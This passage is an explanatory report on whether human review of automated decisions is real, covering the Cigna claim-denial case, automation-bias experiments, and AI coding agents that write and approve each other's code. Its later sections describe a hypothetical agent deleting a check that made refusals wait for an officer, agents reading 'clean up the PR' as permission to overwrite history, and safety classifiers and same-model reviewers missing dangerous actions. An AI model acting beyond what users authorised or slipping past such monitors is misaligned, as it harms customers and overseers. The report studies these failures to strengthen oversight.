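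An average can hide a few careful reviews among many quick ones. But if Cigna's doctors had spent all of the reported 100 hours on selected claims, at five minutes each, they could have read only 1,200 of the 300,000 files, or 0.4%. On these figures, nearly all the denials were rubber-stamped. Cigna denies that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that its doctors used an algorithm to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". A court has not settled whether that is true. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for the denied benefits at the end of March 2025 but allowed them to amend those claims. Courthouse News'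 *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) says that he let at least some plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He relied on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. A company's promise of human review can therefore matter in court even where no law on automated decisions applies.

Cigna also argued that some of the plaintiffs had nothing to do with PxDx. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted this for three of the six after the company produced a doctor's sworn statement. A fourth left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. The remaining two joined Cigna in asking for more time in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August. The parties were still collecting evidence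 and had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action for patients.

### A reviewer who rightly agrees every time

Suppose two officers each approve 100 of a program's refusals in a month, and all 200 refusals are correct. The first officer opens every file, checks the documents against the policy and agrees with the program each time. The second approves all of hers without reading the files. Only the first officer has reviewed the refusals, even though both officers' log entries are identical.

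The difference is that the first officer would have had a good chance of noticing a wrong refusal, and the second would have had none. A review can be real even if the reviewer agrees with every decision. If one refusal in 100 is wrong on average, even an officer who never misses an error has about a 37% chance of finding nothing to change in 100 refusals.

In its draft, the ICO counts a human resources manager as meaningfully involved when they review the data behind an automated lateness alert and then issue the warning that the system had prompted. The draft also says the reviewer should have an "actual impact on the outcome", which, read literally, would exclude someone who always agrees. Given the example, the phrase probably means a real opportunity to affect the outcome.

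In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice relied on a finding that low scores almost always led to refusals, but a careful officer working with an accurate program would also refuse almost every applicant with a low score. The sensible distinction is whether she refuses because of the score or because she independently reaches the same answer from the documents. The court did not have to draw that distinction, since nobody had shown that bank staff were checking the scores against the documents.

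Reading 100 files is worthwhile even if the program turns out to be right every time, because the officer doesn't know in advance which file contains a mistake. If checks over a long period show that a certain kind of refusal is almost never wrong, the insurer could openly automate it and provide the safeguards that the law requires. The ICO gives employers this choice too. Openly automating the decision would be more honest than keeping a review in the policy that officers no longer carry out.

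The first officer must still be able to show what she did. Under the GDPR, the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Under the ICO's 2019 advice, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" them. This could be unfair to a conscientious officer who keeps no notes, but a customer cannot tell her from her colleague. A brief record of the documents she opened and her reason for refusing a disputed claim would help an auditor tell them apart. Without one, the auditor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how long she spent on each file.

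## How often human reviewers catch a machine's errors

An officer who has the whole file, enough time and the power to pay a claim may still approve a wrong refusal. Researchers measure how often this happens by showing people a machine's answer they know is wrong and counting how many people correct it. Most of these experiments use test cases, and many use people with no training in the task, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in a review than of any particular insurer's error rate.

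*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The officer makes an error of commission if she refuses a claim because the scoring sub-agent marked a genuine invoice as false, even though the file contains a bank record of the payment. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a missing document that the sub-agent failed to flag.

People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model helped doctors diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically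 significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have gained little from the model because they asked it poor questions, rather than because they rejected good answers.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which shaped the current debate, Ben Green examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two disputed American risk assessment tools. He used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a specific output at the time the algorithm produces it, which is close to prior review.

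Green compared the oversight these policies require with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably provide it. He argued that requiring human oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look safe, and lets agencies and vendors blame junior staff when it goes wrong. He wanted agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. He did not propose letting algorithms decide alone.

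Some experiments suggest otherwise. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and learned that the program was right 68% of the time. They changed their answer in only a minority of cases. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it.

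These results weaken any claim that people always defer to machines. They don't provide the evidence Green demands, because people who stick to their own view may be rejecting good advice as well as bad. An insurer that relies on its officers to catch wrong refusals should still be able to show that the officers catch them.

### How anchoring works

In the experiments that went better, people usually formed a view before they saw the machine's answer. A later reviewer rarely has that chance, because the refusal is the reason the file is on her desk. The machine's answer can then act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls her judgment towards it:

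1. The officer sees that the scoring sub-agent put the probability of a false invoice at 90%.
2. She starts from 90% and looks for reasons to move away from it.
3. She finds a working phone number and a plausible price, and lowers her estimate to 60%.
4. She stops there because 60% seems reasonable, and refuses the claim.

If she had opened the invoice first, the same phone number and price might have led her to estimate 30%, and she would have paid. Anchoring can therefore produce a wrong refusal even when the officer reads the whole file.

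Researchers measure how much advice changes a person's estimate with the *weight of advice*, which is the change from the person's initial estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the initial estimate to the advice. If an officer values a repair at $4,000, the program's estimate is $1,000 and she settles on $2,500, she has moved $1,500 of a possible $3,000, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

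In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. They add that moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. Moving towards the machine's answer can therefore be reasonable, and does harm only when the machine is wrong. Nobody can calculate how far a machine's refusal moved an officer unless she formed her own estimate before seeing it.

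### Judging before and after seeing the answer

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's rating before or after making their own judgment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain, most of them presumably with no legal training, judged three criminal cases online. For each case they read seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. Each case also came with a rating of the probability of guilt, high or low, which participants believed came from an AI system. The rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group confirmed or modified the rating and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first.

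One group gave a verdict before seeing the AI's rating, and the other gave one after seeing it. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the first group gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of the second. The first group then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it. At that step, only 43.2% of them gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the second group's 34.2%.

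In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which had a wrong AI rating. People who judged before seeing the AI rating again stayed closer to the evidence. When the statements pointed to innocence, they put the probability of guilt at 18.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 28.2 for people who had already seen the wrong rating. This advantage again disappeared at the confirm-or-modify step, where 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

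Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a lasting benefit from judging before seeing AI advice. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, to see AI advice first or to work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. GPT-4 drafted the advice and Yan revised it so that it was right in six scenarios and contained a plausible error in the other six.

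When the advice was misleading, Yan's trainees got both the final plan and the reason right in 53.5% of answers if they judged first, and in 37.3% if they saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, not a significant difference. Judging first therefore helped against misleading advice without clearly doing harm when the advice was good. Agudo and colleagues' participants may have lost the advantage of judging first because they ended by editing the AI's rating, while Yan's trainees gave a full answer of their own. Neither study tested that explanation. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and a panel of experts decided which answers were right.

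Yan also asked the trainees who saw the advice first to reread the scenario, and told them they could keep or change their answer. When the advice was misleading, they still did worse than trainees who had never seen any AI advice. Their task resembles a later review in which the same officer rechecks a refusal she has already approved, and their results suggest that rereading the file may not undo the effect of the first answer.

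If 200 of the 2,000 unreviewed refusals were wrong and officers corrected them at the rates in Yan's experiment, they would correct about 75 if they saw the refusal before judging the case and about 107 if they judged it first, leaving about 125 or 93 wrong refusals in place. Officers who only have to choose between paying and refusing have a simpler task than the trainees had, so their real correction rate could be quite different.

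### Changing an answer without correcting it

In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating. The other 125 changed it, an override rate (the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject) of 83%. But only 58 of those 125 gave the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. They had probably noticed that something was wrong but didn't trust the witness statements enough to reverse the rating.

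Reviewers may also change the wrong outputs. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American pupils' results in a maths test. Of these participants, 184 received predictions from a statistical model or another person and could adjust them. They were less likely to adjust predictions with large errors than those with small ones, and the changes they made to the worst predictions also tended to be smaller. An insurer whose officers often override automated decisions could therefore still let its worst mistakes through.

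### Working professionals

Expertise helps reviewers catch a machine's errors, but experts still accept some of them. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but they also abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical research found rates of 6% to 11%. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own earlier one.

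Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven of them classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had simulated the system and chosen its error rate, so these percentages don't predict what happens in a hospital. The ten correct suggestions at the start could also have made the radiologists more trusting, though an accurate program builds trust in the same way in practice.

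Training in AI did not stop a model's errors from worsening physicians' performance in a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. About 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose version was error-free. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions did improve the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians, but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gain.

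Judges are a closer comparison for claims officers, because they also weigh documents and disputed accounts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists experiments that found anchoring in professional magistrates. Those findings are about anchoring in general, so they don't show how strongly a program's score would affect a magistrate.

These professionals all worked on test cases. Evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret because researchers seldom know the right answer. Officials in Catalonia use the RisCanvi system to assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and Agudo and colleagues cite research showing that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures alone don't establish automation bias, because the 18% applies only to high-risk ratings, while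 the 3.2% covers the officials' decisions generally. If most prisoners receive a low rating and most of those ratings are right, officials could reasonably agree with the system most of the time.

### People and AI together

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the broadest summary of how people perform with generative AI. It uses AI agents to find experiments, extract the results and update a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

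People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, had found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 and worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The two meta-analyses share almost no experiments, so their agreement is meaningful.

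Suppose the scoring sub-agent alone gets 95 claims in 100 right, and an officer alone gets 85. With the score in front of her, the officer may get 92 right, which is better than she does alone but worse than the sub-agent does alone. An insurer therefore has to test the sub-agent with and without an officer to find out which makes refusals more accurate. It may also want a review for reasons other than accuracy, since a customer may need someone who can make an exception.

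The averages combine very different tasks, including writing and other creative work, and do not measure how often people catch errors. Results also vary widely between experiments. The AI agents may have missed or misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. People and AI tended to do better together when they handled different parts of a task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

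### What helps reviewers find errors

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer has the best support of the measures an insurer might try. The support comes from Yan's result, those of Agudo and colleagues, and a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its suggestion did better, although they still showed some automation bias. The evidence comes mainly from laypeople and trainees, and it is mixed on whether the benefit lasts once they see the wrong answer.

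Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide first, with the AI as a second opinion and someone else settling disagreements, but they did not test this. The insurer could use this arrangement for the 2,000 refusals by hiding the score until an officer has recorded her own decision. It would also have to mix in claims that the system had paid, because if every file in her queue were a refusal, she would already know the system's decision.

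Showing reviewers how reliable the machine is can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence from professionals, but it comes from a single preprint, and these physicians received extra information as well as a prompt to be careful. If the three models shared an error with ChatGPT, a green rating could make that error harder to catch. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* supports simple warnings, but its participants were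 non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If an insurer lets an officer approve a refusal with one click but requires a form to pay the claim, wrong refusals are more likely to go uncorrected.

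Higher stakes only partly offset the effects of AI advice in one experiment, with about 850 participants, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). The advice lowered participants' accuracy by about 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by about 11 when something was. It also cut by about 30 points the share of answers in which they declined to judge, and the stakes made no significant difference to that drop. A confident answer on the screen may likewise stop a claims officer from asking for more documents, as she should when she can't tell whether an invoice is genuine.

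The evidence for three other common proposals is indirect:

- **Written reasons for agreeing.** Yan required a reason from every trainee, whether they judged first or saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show whether giving reasons helps. Many trainees who saw misleading advice first adopted its reason along with its plan.
- **Smaller queues.** Under time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists relied more on the AI. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but their errors were larger when they did. This suggests that more time per case would help, but the researchers limited the time for each image and did not vary the number of images.
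- **Feedback.** Sele and Chugunova gave their participants no feedback on their predictions, and neither did Yan on the trainees' answers. Reviewers who never learn which approvals were wrong have little chance to improve, but these experiments cannot show how much feedback would help.

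## AI agents that delegate and approve in software pipelines

Software teams commonly require a second person to check a code change before it reaches users. AI agents now write many of these changes and other agents review them, so agents can do both jobs in the same deployment pipeline.

Suppose the routing fault in the refusals example began when refusal letters were piling up unsent and an engineer at the insurer asked a coding agent to clear the backlog. The agent assigned one sub-agent to rewrite the code that sends letters and another to review the rewrite. The rewrite removed a status check that looked redundant, but for some claims only that check held back the letter until an officer had approved the refusal.

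### One code change, step by step

The change moves through the pipeline as a pull request, a proposal to alter the shared code. Colleagues can see the edits line by line, comment on them and approve them. Merging the pull request adds the edits to the shared code, and a release puts that code into use.

| Step | What a person could see and stop | How the record can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer gives the agent a task | The instruction, before any work starts | The ticket states the goal but not which methods she would accept |
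| The agent splits the task | The plan, if the tool displays one | A sub-agent's log treats the agent's instruction as the engineer's |
| A sub-agent writes the code | Each edit, and each command that needs permission | The code's history names the wrong author |
| Another sub-agent reviews it | The edits and the reviewer's comments | The approval appears under an account that people also use |
| Automated tests run | The results, and the tests themselves | The log keeps the pass mark but not what the tests covered |
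| A permission check allows the merge | The complete change, before it enters the shared code | The log shows that a rule allowed the merge, but not who set the rule |
| The pipeline releases the code | The release, which she can halt | The log names whoever started the release, but not who approved each change in it |

The engineer's best chance to catch the missing status check would have been at the pull request, where it appears as a deleted line. An approval step also has to be able to stop the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where code can still run after the reviewer rejects it, from a gate that blocks rejected code.

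When one AI agent delegates to another, it is easy to lose track of who authorised what. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A sub-agent sees the coordinating agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs an automated check when the coordinating agent delegates a task, while the task is still recognisable as that agent's own choice. This check can refuse the task. A second check, when the sub-agent returns its work, only adds a warning. Public agencies face a similar problem when a delegate passes on a legal power.

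A pipeline can log each delegation as a separate event. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a specification that lists an application's agents, tools and human checkpoints and limits what each may do. Software outside the agents enforces those limits and records what passes between them. They have built a prototype of selected parts. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of machine learning systems in use and found that existing tools seldom connect a system's technical history with the people accountable for it.

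The author recorded for a piece of code can also be wrong. Some coding tools add a "Co-authored-by" line to the code's history. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a bug in the code editor VS Code that credited an AI tool with code it had not written. In *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a discussion among Python developers, one contributor objects to crediting agents at all, arguing that an author should be someone who can be held responsible and that an agent is a tool. An auditor needs to know both which program wrote the code and who is responsible for it, but a single author field can record only one of them.

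### How much of the code people still review

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. These are the companies' own counts of who wrote the code, and they don't show who checked it.

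The fullest evidence on checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with AI's help. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

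The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share approved without any comment stayed at about half, though some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

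If the 89% also held in early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time had no human review. By April 2026, the company was producing 310 pull requests in the time it had previously taken to produce 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but much more slowly than the total.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the missing reviews did no harm, because a team undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and people were examining a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues also warn that these measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard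 to maintain.

Studies disagree on whether AI-written changes pass through review faster. At the company He and colleagues studied, these changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, possibly because they were narrower in scope. He and colleagues compared more similar changes, but only at one company, which gave its developers unlimited AI tools.

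### Who approves an agent's actions

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

An approval rate of 97% could be right if nearly all the commands are safe. To test whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them, replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. None of the dangerous commands ran, and the testers were not working on their own code, where they might have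 been more careful.

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

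The classifier does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 ambiguous scenarios, where the miss rate was 81%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, an agent took a request to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission to overwrite the code's history.

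Anthropic sells the product it tested, so independent results deserve particular attention. Still, its experiment is strong evidence that people can click "approve" without properly reviewing the action. Replacing the click with a classifier may be safer for routine commands, but it removes the person from the decision. An auditor who finds an action marked "allowed" needs to know which mode was on before treating the entry as a person's approval.

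### Reading 48,700 lines a day

Some projects produce more code than the people in charge could read even if they did nothing else. In one project, agents supervised by a single engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. The port (a rewrite of a working program for a different language or system) came to 535,496 lines.

1. Dividing 535,496 lines by 11 days gives about 48,700 lines a day.
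2. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, a day's output takes about 122 hours to read.
3. A reviewer who reads for eight hours a day would cover 3,200 lines, or under 7% of it.
4. Keeping up would take 15 or 16 reviewers doing nothing else.

The conclusion does not depend on the assumed reading speed. To finish in an eight-hour day, the engineer would have to read more than 6,000 lines an hour, or about 1.7 lines a second. One engineer could not have followed a rule that required a person to read every line before the merge.

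The natural reply is that nobody needs to read all the code, because tests can give assurance that reading cannot. This argument suits a port well because the old program already gives the right answers. A computer can feed the same inputs to both versions and compare the results thousands of times. It can repeat the comparison after every edit, whereas a human reader would have to start again. Tests may also reveal faults that people miss when they read code.

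Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Suppose the insurer's tests confirm that every refusal produces exactly one letter, addressed to the right customer. The rewritten code passes, although some letters now go out before an officer has approved the refusal. More generally, Jarmak argues that passing tests and a short list of edits may not show a reviewer the riskiest decisions. The insurer needed a test that tries to send a letter without an approval and fails if the letter goes out. To write that test, someone has to know that the approval rule exists, and a human reviewer's time may be better spent identifying such rules than reading the code line by line.

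Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they cannot, development of that piece stops until they can. A supervising engineer could pass without having read every line, or fail despite having approved them all. The audits would not satisfy a rule that requires a review of each change, but they test understanding, which an approval in a log does not show.

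### When one model checks another

A team that cannot read everything a model writes may have a second model review it. How much this helps depends on how many of the first model's errors the second can find.

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, or 4%. A reviewer that misses 30% of the faults lets 12 through, or 1.2% of the changes. A reviewer that misses 80% lets 32 through, or 3.2%. The log looks almost the same in both cases because both reviewers approve the great majority of changes.

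The same model can have both miss rates. It may catch 70% of faults in code that people wrote and only 20% in code from a copy of itself:

1. The writing model checks its own work and corrects the faults it can recognise.
2. The faults that remain are mostly ones it cannot recognise.
3. A reviewing model with the same training tends to overlook the same kinds of fault.
4. It therefore approves many of the faults that the writer left.

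In the insurer's pipeline, the writing sub-agent removed the status check because it looked redundant. A reviewing sub-agent with the same model and the same instruction to clear the backlog could easily reach the same conclusion. Neither had read the policy that requires an officer's approval.

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different faults. Three reviewers that each miss 30% of faults independently would together miss 2.7%, leaving about one faulty change in 1,000. If all three miss the same faults, 12 in 1,000 remain, as with a single reviewer. Unanimous approval therefore doesn't prove that a change is correct, just as repeated agreement didn't prove correctness in Yorke's test.

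Anthropic's experiment with paid testers hints that people and programs share blind spots as well. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier let through (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (about 15%). Letting either the classifier or the testers refuse a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

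Teams can make a reviewer more independent by giving it different information. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from its classifier's input so that they cannot lead it to treat a dangerous action as harmless. When Anthropic put the explanations and the results of earlier commands back in, the classifier did worse at spotting actions that went too far. For the insurer, a reviewer that had the claims policy but no information about the backlog would have been more likely to flag the deleted check. A model from another company might also help, although models trained on similar material could still make the same mistakes.

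Even a reviewer that misses 80% of the faults helps, because it removes eight of the 40. But a team that reports "two independent approvals" should know the second model's miss rate on faults that the first model makes, because a test on faults in human code could give a much lower rate.

### Whether an agent can be the second person

Two-person rules come from an older idea, the separation of duties, which bars whoever makes a change from also approving it. Bashmatica, a newsletter for software engineers, compares this separation to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear weapon. GitHub, a code-hosting service, has a setting that requires someone other than the author of the latest edits to approve them.

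SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework for showing that nobody has tampered with a piece of software. At its fourth and highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch, such as the main version of the code. They can be the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Any edits made during the review must also be reviewed. SLSA was slow to adopt the requirement, and SLSA (2025) called two-party review a controversial topic in its community.

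An agent cannot be one of the two trusted people SLSA requires for a change, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation. If an agent uploads a change under its own account and the engineer who gave it the task approves it, only one person has taken part, so the change needs another human reviewer. If the engineer uploads the agent's work as her own, she counts as one of the two and a colleague can be the other. An auditor should therefore count the people behind a change rather than the accounts.

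SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy. Its examples are programs that move code from one place to another and Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project uses. An earlier SLSA draft described a trusted robot as automation that could "propose and/or approve changes". The current definition covers automation that acts in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity or code no one person can influence. A general coding agent fits this definition poorly, since it does whatever the engineer asks. Where an exemption applies, it waives the two-person review for that change but does not make the robot count as the second person.

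There is a reasonable case for changing the rule, because if a tested program catches more faults than a tired colleague, insisting on the colleague could make the software less safe. But two-person review also guards against a dishonest insider, and an agent that the insider controls offers little protection. Two-person review also leaves someone who can answer for the change. On the mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, a contributor argued that the human who submits an agent's code is solely responsible for defending it. Another, Sasha, agreed and suggested letting maintainers require a trusted human reviewer for tool-generated code. The sensible arrangement is to add the program's review to the human one and let either block the change.

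Any rule of this kind is hard to follow in an emergency. When a fault is stopping customers from making claims, an engineer may need to release a fix at night with no colleague available. Many organisations have a procedure that allows this and requires someone to review the fix soon afterwards. Unlike the insurer's policy on refusals, such a procedure establishes in advance that approval may come after the release in a limited set of cases.

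SLSA's two-person requirement has no exception for emergencies. Two people must agree to a change before it goes in, and the organisation must show that it has enforced this rule continuously. If a team switches the requirement off for an hour to release a fix, the record of continuous enforcement restarts from a later version of the code. The team may still have followed its own emergency procedure, however an auditor judges the later approval.

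### Changes that a team can undo and effects that it cannot

Reviewing code after it is merged can still be useful because teams can usually undo a change. Version control keeps earlier versions, so an engineer who finds a fault can restore the previous one. Anthropic relies on this when it lets its agent edit files inside a project without the classifier checking the edits first, since people can review them later.

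Restoring the code does not undo what it did while it was running. The team can recover deleted customer records only if it has a copy. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the recovery data was exposed to the same failure as the original data, so the backup offered no protection. An auditor should check that someone has restored data from the backup and that the agent has no access to the backup.

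Disclosure is even harder to undo. SLSA warns that removing content from a code repository may leave copies in backups or on developers' machines. If an agent publishes a customer's medical file, the insurer can delete the page, but anyone who has already read the file will still know what was in it.

Anthropic used a 0-to-10 scale to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can reverse it, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing, and another AI model did the grading. The scale is still useful because it ranks actions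 by the harm that would remain after the team tried to repair it.

Prior review matters most for the actions at the top of such a scale. A team might let an agent change the wording of an internal page and review the change the next day, but require a person's approval before the agent deletes records or sends data outside the company. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs prior approval. The insurer's engineer could restore the deleted status check in a minute, and refusals would again wait for an officer, but the 2,000 customers would already have received their letters.

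## How an audit finds out whether anyone reviewed a decision

An approval in a log shows that a person or program approved the decision, but not that anyone reviewed it. To find out whether anyone did, an auditor can trace each decision to a named person, compare the time spent with the time the work needs, and check how often reviewers change the result. Two stronger tests are to plant known errors in the queue and to have people decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first decision.

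In the refusals example, the auditor has two groups to test: the 8,000 refusals that officers approved before the letters went out, and the 2,000 that the manager approved afterwards.

### Tracing each refusal to a person and a time

The auditor starts from the refusal letters, because a list of approvals would leave out any refusal that nobody approved. For each letter, the auditor looks up who, if anyone, approved the refusal and whether they did so before the letter went out. The count of letters should come from outside the claims system, such as from the printing company's invoices, because the fault that skipped the officers could also have dropped some refusals from the insurer's own list.

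Each approval should be traceable to one person who was at work that day and had the authority to pay the claim. An approval from an account that several officers share, or that an AI agent can use, doesn't meet this standard.

This test depends on what the log keeps. If the manager's approvals filled an empty field without recording the date, all 10,000 refusals would look properly approved. If the approval records for 500 refusals have disappeared, the auditor can't tell whether officers approved those refusals on time or skipped them. The share without a timely approval is then between 20% and 25%, unless other records, such as a log of the files each officer opened that day, narrow the range.

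Tracing finds reviews that the insurer skipped. It can't find rubber stamps, because they leave the same entry as a careful review.

### Why a signature is weak evidence

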